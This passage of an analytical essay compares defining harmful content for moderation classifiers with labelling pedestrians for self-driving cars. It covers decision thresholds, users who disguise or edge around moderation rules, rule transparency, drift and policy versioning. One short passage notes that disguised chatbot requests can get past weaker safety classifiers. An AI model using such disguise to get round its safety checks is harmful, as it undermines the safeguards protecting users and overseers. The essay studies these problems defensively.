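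An outside body could at least ask a company what its threshold implies about the relative harm of misses and false positives. If the classifier's scores are calibrated, a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false positive, which is 99 times as bad at 0.01 and 4 times as bad at 0.2. With a sample of decisions near the threshold and reliable labels for them, an auditor could work out this ratio even if the company had never calculated it, and then check whether it was the same for each dialect.

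Regulators would find it easier to use such a ratio for cars than for hate speech. Most people agree that killing a pedestrian is far worse than braking for a shadow, even if they would disagree about how much worse. People who disagree about whether a joke about a religion is hateful are likely to also disagree about how bad it would be to leave it up. Even if a platform gave them a perfectly calibrated probability that its moderators would call the joke hateful, they would still want different thresholds.

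## People who change their behaviour to avoid the definition

A company chooses its threshold by testing a classifier on messages that people have already written. Once the classifier starts blocking messages, people notice which ones it blocks, and some of them write differently.

Suppose a man posts that the followers of a certain religion are vermin, and a platform with Meta's policy removes the post. He might repeat the insult in a form that his readers will understand but the classifier won't detect (disguise). He might move to content just outside the written rule (boundary-seeking), such as an attack on the religion's teachings instead of its followers, since the policy doesn't cover attacks on concepts. Or he might argue that the platform shouldn't remove such posts (contest).

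A disguised post is still hate speech, so the remedy is a classifier that can detect it. With boundary-seeking, the classifier is right to allow the new post, so a platform that wants it removed has to change the policy. When people contest a rule, they may all agree that a post breaks it and still disagree about whether the rule is a good one.

Platforms often use "borderline" for both disguised violations and content designed to stay just within the rules. *Boundaries to Borderline Content* (2025), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, points out that some borderline content is illegal content with a concealed meaning. A team that misses this may rewrite a rule that was already adequate.

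### Coded words

People who spread toxic content on a public platform can disguise it only so far before they lose most of their audience. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) assumes that they want as many readers as possible to understand it, and the more they alter their wording, the fewer readers can follow. This limit is weaker in private, where two people can agree on a code beforehand. A request to a chatbot has to make sense only to the chatbot, so if a safety classifier is worse than the chatbot at interpreting disguised wording, changing the policy won't fix that weakness.

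Many people who use coded words have nothing prohibited to hide. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined 200,913 videos from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels that retell film plots. Most of the channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos had altered sensitive words in their captions. These are minimum figures, because Zhao counted only one way of altering words. Creators altered words about killing 5.5% of the time, and superlatives such as "first" and "most" 1.8% of the time.

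The superlatives suggest that creators were worried about China's advertising law, which prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" and which Douyin enforces on merchants. A Douyin vice-president has said that the restriction doesn't apply to ordinary users and that many lists of supposedly sensitive words are rumours, but film narrators avoid the words anyway. In a sample of captions, two commercial tools for checking text before posting caught only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and flagged about 4,000 that creators had left unchanged. Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms actually moderate.

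Creators seem to respond to a real rule they know about. In the 498 videos with built-in advertisements, they altered superlatives more often than in other videos the same channels posted on the same day (3.0% compared with 2.2%). They altered words about the police less often (1.3% compared with 3.3%), which Zhao couldn't explain.

*How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024) reports that TikTok users from all backgrounds censor their own wording, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. The creators interviewed for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023) considered the moderation inconsistent and biased, so they used coded words both to evade it and to protest against it. A classifier trained to treat altered spelling as a sign of wrongdoing would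 therefore flag film narrators, and probably also people who already have too many harmless posts removed.

### Content just inside the rules

*Borderline Content* (2023), from GIFCT, a counter-terrorism forum of technology companies, gives "borderline" two meanings. It can mean content that is lawful but unfit for a public forum, or content that comes close to breaking a platform's own rules. People can adjust what they post to stay just within the law or the platform's rules, but the platform can change only its rules.

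Moving the line between allowed and prohibited content may not help much. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described this problem in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018). Packt Hub, a technology publisher, reported that Facebook's research had found people engage more with content as it approaches the line, wherever the company draws it, even when they say they don't like it. Facebook responded by showing posts to fewer people the closer they came to the line. If such a post gets twice as much engagement per viewer as an ordinary one, the platform has to halve its audience to cancel the extra engagement.

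YouTube made a similar change in 2019. It reported a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Rogers (2025), in *The need for greater transparency*, objects that platforms don't release the information outsiders would need to check such claims. They also don't explain how they measure closeness to a rule.

A classifier's score is an unreliable measure of how close a post is to breaking a rule, though Meta does reduce the visibility of posts that its systems predict are likely to break one. A middling score can also mean that the classifier can't interpret the post, and Tasawong and colleagues found that doubtful text often gets a score near 0 or 1 instead.

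It is also hard to tell who is deliberately avoiding a definition. In the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), one of the three cases was an Instagram post with drawings of the Odal rune, an old letter that the Nazis adopted and neo-Nazis still use. The caption gave a history of the rune that left out the Nazis, and offered prints for sale. The artist may simply have liked runes, or may have left out the Nazis to avoid breaking Meta's rules. Meta and the board both concluded that the post could stay up because it didn't glorify a hateful ideology.

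That seems right, since labellers rarely have good evidence of why somebody stopped short of a rule. Meta could have closed the gap by banning the rune, but its *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) acknowledges that a complete ban on such symbols could limit discussions of history, linguistics and art. Most people whose behaviour falls just outside a rule didn't change it to avoid the rule.

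### Arguing that the rule is wrong

Meta used to remove any post that called someone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, the Oversight Board found the rule far too broad, because the word has several meanings and doesn't always express praise. The board wanted Meta to remove such posts only if they also contained a signal of violence or broke another rule. A better classifier wouldn't have solved the problem, because even a perfect one would have removed every post the old rule covered.

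Meta had proposed six signals of violence and the board recommended three, so Meta said in its response to the board that it planned a labelling exercise to find out what the shorter list would miss. It later accepted the recommendation in full. A perception team could test a new ruling on stopped cyclists in the same way, by labelling a sample under both versions of the guide before changing it.

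After the change, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*. This suggests the old rule had suppressed a good deal of speech. But the figure doesn't show how many of the extra posts were harmless, or how much of the rise was due to news events.

Most users who object to a removal can challenge only the decision about their own post. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and platforms reversed 30% of them. A reversal restores the post or account but usually leaves the policy unchanged. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms instead of removing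 content reported as illegal, so someone who thinks a definition is wrong usually has to persuade the company that wrote it.

### Pedestrians who expect the car to stop

Most of a pedestrian detector's difficult cases come from fog, darkness, parked cars and objects that rarely appear on the road. Pedestrians have good reason to want an approaching car to recognise them. Somebody can deliberately interfere with a detector, but this is less common than bad weather.

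People may still change how they cross the road. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model a pedestrian and a car competing to go first. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian gives way to a human driver but steps out in front of a self-driving car, because she knows it won't be drunk or distracted and will obey the law.

A simplified version shows why. Let G be what she gains by crossing at once, L what she loses if the car hits her, and q the chance that it fails to stop. Crossing is worthwhile if (1 − q) × G > q × L, which means that

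q < G / (G + L).

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian should cross only when the chance that the car won't stop is below about one in a million. She can't rely on a human driver that much, but she might come to rely on a machine that much.

This prediction comes from a model and assumes the pedestrian knows which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caution that she may not be able to tell while self-driving and human-driven cars share the road. Even if the prediction is right, she isn't evading the definition of a pedestrian, because her plan works only if the detector recognises her. But people would walk into traffic more often, so a carmaker that relied on old crossing data, or assumed like Uber that nobody jaywalks, would be increasingly wrong as its cars became better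 at stopping.

### Whether hazard analysis needs a world that doesn't respond

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the conditions that could make a system fail dangerously, such as low sun or a child behind a van, and reduce the risk from each. A sceptic might say that this can't work for harm classifiers, because it assumes the hazards won't change in response. Unlike the weather, people who post threats can switch to another disguise when the first one stops working.

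Fixing a classifier's weakness can help much less when people adapt. Suppose 40% of the threats that a classifier misses share one form of disguise. Teaching it to catch that disguise reduces the misses by 40% if nobody adapts, but by only 10% if three-quarters of the senders find another disguise that works.

Car safety does take some account of how people react to the system. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car has broken. Its scope includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could cover a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to manage without her. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so it doesn't cover attackers who look for ways to make the system fail.

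Much of the method also works for harm classifiers, because many of their errors occur when nobody is trying to evade detection. A classifier may misread an unfamiliar dialect, a quotation, or a message without its context. A team can list these conditions, test each one, and expect a fix to keep working as long as people use language in much the same way.

Past frequency is a poor guide to the risk of failures that people can cause on purpose. A disguise found in one message in a million this week may appear in thousands of messages next week if it works. The analysis also has to cover who gains from a failure, how much effort it takes to cause, and what those people would do after a fix. The team needs testers who try to get past each new version, and it should expect their results to go out of date. It should also list gaps in the policy separately from failures of recognition, because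 retraining the classifier can't close a gap in the policy.

### Whether to publish the rules

Facebook kept its reviewers' detailed guidelines private until April 2018 because it didn't want users to game the system, according to Cheddar's *Facebook Wants to Be More Transparent With Its Content Policy*. Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, said the company released them so that users could see where it drew the line and outside experts could suggest improvements. Macdonald and Vaughan (2023), in *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values*, add that clear definitions give users fair warning and limit moderators' discretion.

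Some of Meta's rules are still private. Meta told the Oversight Board that its internal definition of a "reference" to a hateful ideology was broader than the public one, so a user could obey the published rule and still lose a post. Meta also sorts hate symbols into three groups, and users don't know which symbols are in which group. It judges symbols like the Odal rune in context, but generally removes those in a much larger group unless the post discusses or condemns them.

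The board had earlier urged Meta to publish its list of the most dangerous organisations and individuals. Meta refused, arguing that this could help "bad actors" get round enforcement and endanger its employees. SMEX, a digital rights group, complains that Meta also withheld enforcement figures, saying people might misinterpret them without the list. After the 2025 decision, Meta agreed to describe its approach to references more clearly, but it was still considering how much to reveal about symbols.

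Economists and computer scientists have modelled this dispute as a game between a classifier's designer and people who adjust their behaviour to get a better result from it. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, define that price as the designer's cost when users can see the algorithm divided by the cost when they can't. Their model assumes that users can game only an algorithm they can see. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assume that people who can't see the classifier try to infer how it works and game it anyway. They define the "price of opacity" as the prediction error with a hidden classifier minus the error with an open one, and identify a condition under which hiding the classifier makes predictions worse. The Chinese film narrators fit the second model better, since they altered their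 captions based on rumours.

Later work also suggests that revealing a classifier can help when people aren't simply opponents. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), a designer chooses classifiers partly at random. Revealing the random choices helps when people's interests partly match the designer's, though hiding them helps against a pure adversary. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding it can multiply the worst-case limit on mistakes by 1 / (1 − γ), where γ sets the weighting, so a γ of 0.9 can make the limit ten times as high.

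These results are about revealing a classifier, which discloses more than publishing a policy does. A platform can publish its definition of a threat, with examples, while keeping private its thresholds and the signals it uses to detect disguise. Film narrators would then know what they could write, and somebody disguising a threat would learn little new. Rogers, who argues for more openness, also accepts that too much detail would help malign actors. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to set out their restrictions in their terms and to give users reasons for each decision.

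Publishing a general rule while keeping its details private is less useful when the details are the definition. If a company keeps its list of banned organisations private, users don't have fair notice of which ones are banned. For weapon instructions, a company can announce that it blocks certain areas of virology, so that a biologist knows why her question was refused. But if it also published exactly how much technical detail it permits, a poisoner would learn how much he could get.

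In driving, the carmaker has more reason than the pedestrian to exploit a published rule. The US braking standard specifies its two false activation tests, the steel plate and the parked vehicles, so a carmaker could tune its system to those scenes and neglect others. A regulator could adopt the platforms' compromise by publishing what counts as unnecessary braking but keeping some test scenes private. Carmakers would probably object that they couldn't be sure a car would pass before they built it.

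## Definitions that change over time

A definition can go out of date even if nobody tries to evade it. People writing labelling guides for street scenes in 2015 had little reason to mention electric scooters, because few people rode them. Engineers call such changes drift, and three things can change.

| What changes | Driving data | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Electric scooters appear on the road | A new slang term appears |
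| The meaning of an input | Cyclists start to wear the bright vests that used to identify construction workers | A harmless word becomes an insult, or people adopt a slur as a name for themselves |
| The rule | A dataset gains a class | A platform rewrites its policy |

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) applies the standard mathematical terms for drift to moderation. Let x be a message and y its label. In virtual drift, such as the arrival of new slang, p(x) changes, so some messages become more or less common, but p(y | x), the probability that a given message counts as abusive, stays the same. In real drift, p(y | x) changes. This can happen because a manager decides to reject more comments, or because a word becomes an insult while the rule stays the same.

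Software can find new inputs without labels. In the German newspaper comments that Justen and colleagues studied, the word "corona" first appeared after October 2019, and readers used it 3,019 times in March and April 2020. But a word count doesn't show whether a new term is abusive. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) describes a model trained to look up unfamiliar Chinese expressions before it labels a sentence.

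Data can only partly show how a word's meaning has changed. "Gammon" is a British word for ham that became a political insult. A program could detect the word appearing near mentions of politicians instead of food, but a person would still have to judge whether it was an attack. Old and new meanings can also coexist. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, has a test set of 790 examples covering 316 terms, and labellers considered exactly half of the examples harmful.

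Deciding to change a rule doesn't change the posts that arrive, so the posts contain no sign of the decision. A jump in the share of posts that moderators reject might reveal the change, but a week of bad news could cause the same jump.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Platforms change their rules often. The change log for Meta's old hate speech policy lists 25 versions between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months. The largest recent change came on 7 January 2025, when Meta renamed the policy "hateful conduct" and rewrote much of it. Mark Zuckerberg justified the change by saying that restrictions on topics like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" (quoted in Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*).

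Meta's *Hateful Conduct* includes a marked-up comparison with the 2024 text. The list of protected characteristics and the basic definition of a direct attack on people stayed the same, but what counts as an attack changed. Tier 1 is the more severe of the policy's two levels.

| Post | 2024 rule | 2025 rule | Label made under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that gay people are mentally ill | Tier 2 | Allowed | Now wrong |
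| Argues that women should not serve in the army | Tier 2 | Allowed | Now wrong |
| Calls everyone of a certain faith a thief | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Right, but with the wrong severity |
| Compares Black people to farm equipment | Tier 1, as an object | Tier 1, as a harmful stereotype | Right, but under the wrong heading |
| Says "I hate" a protected group | Tier 2 | No longer listed | Unclear |
| Argues for imprisoning a protected group | Not listed | Tier 2 | May be missing |

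Schneider lists the farm equipment comparison and the whole "criminals" section among the things Meta now allows, but Meta had moved most of this material instead of deleting it. The Independent points out that the public policy only summarises the more detailed rules that moderators follow, so a deleted line doesn't prove that moderators now treat such posts differently. For example, the line on "I hate" was deleted, but the introduction to the new policy still says that Meta removes expressions of contempt. There is much less doubt about calling gay people mentally ill, because the new policy explicitly permits it.

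Meta also deleted a sentence explaining that it had the policy because hate speech creates intimidation and exclusion and may promote offline violence (Fortune, 2025). The deletion doesn't directly change any label, but labellers now have less guidance on cases the policy doesn't list.

Suppose a company has 10,000 posts that labellers flagged under the 2024 rule, and each label says only "hateful". Someone has to reread them all to find which ones are now allowed. If each label named the clause the post broke, the company could pull out the claims about mental illness and leave the comparisons to vermin alone. It would also have to search the posts marked harmless for calls to imprison people.

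The old labels are still correct under the old rule. Academics who labelled posts under their own definition of hate speech don't need to change anything, since Meta's decision doesn't affect that definition. But anyone who uses Meta's removal figures to track hate speech should expect a break in the data in January 2025 that may have little to do with what people posted.

### How much accuracy classifiers lose

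*HALTT* (2026), which describes a lexicon of hateful words covering more than a century, reports that studies consistently find hate speech classifiers become much less accurate on text written long before or after their training data. The size of the loss is harder to determine.

Justen and colleagues used 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on other comments from the last eight months.

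| Test month | F1, trained on the first year | F1, trained on the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The classifier trained on the older data lost 0.182 between November and June. The other classifier lost 0.121, even though about a third of its training data came from the test period. Outdated training data therefore probably explains only part of the drop. The pandemic comments may have been harder to judge, or the moderators may have changed what they rejected.

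In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues trained classifiers on four-month blocks of comments. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but hardly at all on earlier ones, perhaps because news stories keep using old vocabulary while adding to it. These classifiers relied on counts of common words and word pairs, which made new words a particular problem. Performance can also decline in more advanced models. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study in which the F1 of a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, fell by 0.227 within six months of test data.

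*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 for the hateful class of 0.76 on posts from 2017 and 0.60 on posts from 2022. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on older word associations, such as gammon with ham.

I think most of this fall occurred because hateful posts became rarer, which lowers F1 for that class even if the model's error rates stay the same. The shares can be estimated from FLAN-T5-small, which found no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled everything harmless, its F1 for harmless posts is 2h / (1 + h), where h is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 then imply that the hateful share fell from about half to about 29%. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it found about 80% of the hateful posts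 in both years and wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022, a modest increase.

Their other experiment avoids this problem. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined one that kept the meaning the same, so the label shouldn't have changed. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so for more than 10%. A model's rank on four standard hate speech benchmarks didn't reliably predict its rank in either experiment.

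### The end of the Perspective API

Measuring change over time requires an instrument that stays the same. Many researchers used Perspective, the toxicity scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service.

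Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 100,000 prompts in February 2023 that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical. A researcher who compared a new chatbot's fresh scores with an old chatbot's published ones could easily have reported a change in Perspective as an improvement in chatbots.

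Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark only about six months old at the time. The results changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd in the ranking from least to most toxic. They advised benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever a model is added. If the control scores change, the older models need rescoring too.

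After Perspective closes, its published scores will remain, but researchers won't be able to check them or score a new model's output on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a successor on the same texts to measure how far its scores differ, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for text outside the archive.

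They recommend that new projects use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. Moving to another company's hosted service could bring back the old problem. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change.

### Changing the rules for driving data

Carmakers and their suppliers have similar trouble with their own labelling guides. In interviews between September 2024 and February 2025, people told Saeeda and colleagues that teams often revised a guide only after labellers came across something it didn't cover, and then sent finished batches back for correction. One interviewee gave the example of adding a new property to already labelled objects. Labellers sometimes had to follow a new rule before anyone had updated the documentation or trained them. In other cases, the labelling software couldn't yet record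 what the new rule required.

Unclear definitions, such as one that leaves open whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, are more likely to be revised, and the effects of those revisions are harder to trace. Saeeda and colleagues describe version-controlled labelling guides as current practice, yet one interviewee couldn't work out which version of the labels had caused which problem. The same person said version conflicts had destroyed 15% of a project's 3D labels. The researchers recommend linking every batch to the version of the guide that its labellers used.

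Adding a class can be fairly easy if it takes no examples from the existing classes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong et al., 2025) describes a driving dataset that originally had 23 object classes, with each object marked by a 3D box. An extension added seven classes for the surroundings, such as vegetation and drivable surface, and a label for each of 1.1 billion lidar points. The team first gave the points inside each box that box's class. People then labelled the surroundings and corrected doubtful points, such as those where a car's wheels meet the ground.

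The original boxes could stay as they were because the definition of a car hadn't changed. Splitting an old class is harder. If a team decides that people on electric scooters are no longer pedestrians, the old "pedestrian" labels don't show which people were on scooters.

### Maintaining a definition

The same procedure would serve a perception team and a policy team:

1. Give each edition of the guide a version number, and never edit an old one.
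2. Store the version number with every label.
3. When a rule changes, find the labels it could affect.
4. Relabel those examples and keep the old labels.
5. Rerun a fixed set of tests.

According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), Pinterest ties each label to a fixed version of its policy. When the policy changes, experts relabel a trusted test set under the new rule and compare the two sets of labels to see what the change does before the company alters any classifier. The company then tests all its labellers, human and machine, against the new labels.

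Suppose version 3 of a labeling guide for driving data counts people on electric scooters as pedestrians, and version 4 counts them as riders because they move faster than people on foot. The author publishes version 4 with its date, the changed sentence and the reason for the change. The version numbers stored with the labels show that 500,000 pedestrian labels were made under version 3.

Those labels don't record scooters, so an engineer runs an open-vocabulary detector over the images with the phrase "electric scooter". It picks out 6,000 pedestrians. Labellers find that 4,000 of them are riding scooters and the rest are walking past parked ones. They also check a random 3,000 of the other 494,000 pedestrians and find three on scooters, which suggests the search missed about 500 riders. The team can search again with a different phrase or accept that roughly one scooter rider in nine still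 has the old label.

The team updates its test set in the same way, but checks every pedestrian in it by hand because the set is small. It retrains the detector and runs the old and new detectors on the test set with version 4 labels. The new detector should do better on scooter riders and no worse on everyone else. Tian and colleagues also rerun an unchanged model on unchanged data. If the score changes, the software has a fault. A separate test on recent content shows whether the model performs well on new inputs.

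A policy team could follow the same steps for Meta's rule on mental illness, but the search would be less reliable. Keywords would find posts that explicitly call gay people mentally ill but miss a post that says a man should see a doctor about his boyfriend. The team would need a larger random sample and would spend more of its budget rereading posts whose labels would stay the same.

### What a classifier that reads its policy saves

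With a policy-conditioned classifier, a company can change a definition by editing the prompt, without relabelling its training data or retraining the model. But each edited prompt still needs a version number, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that people track prompts no more carefully than they used to track models. A new policy also won't help the model interpret a slang term that was absent from its training data.

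The test labels still go out of date. Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, and a new exception makes 30 of the flagged ones acceptable. A classifier that follows the new policy perfectly scores 97% against the old labels, while one that ignores the change can score 100%. Majumdar and colleagues warn that anyone who later trains a model on their Bluesky labels must account for changes in both the posts and the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that people also misjudge images when a small clause changes the right answer, so relabelling needs care as well.

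*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also titled *Case as Judge*, measures how a policy revision affects several kinds of classifier. Its dataset was 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform RedNote. A revised policy with detailed exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The average precision of a model trained on labelled posts fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. A model that had the policy in its prompt did about as well as before on safe posts, but its precision on medium-risk posts fell from 52.0% to 39.7%.

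The score of the researchers' own system, which votes among similar past cases, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% after the policy changed and someone updated the labels of the affected cases. The researchers could compare the systems before and after the change only because they had labels for the same posts under both policies.
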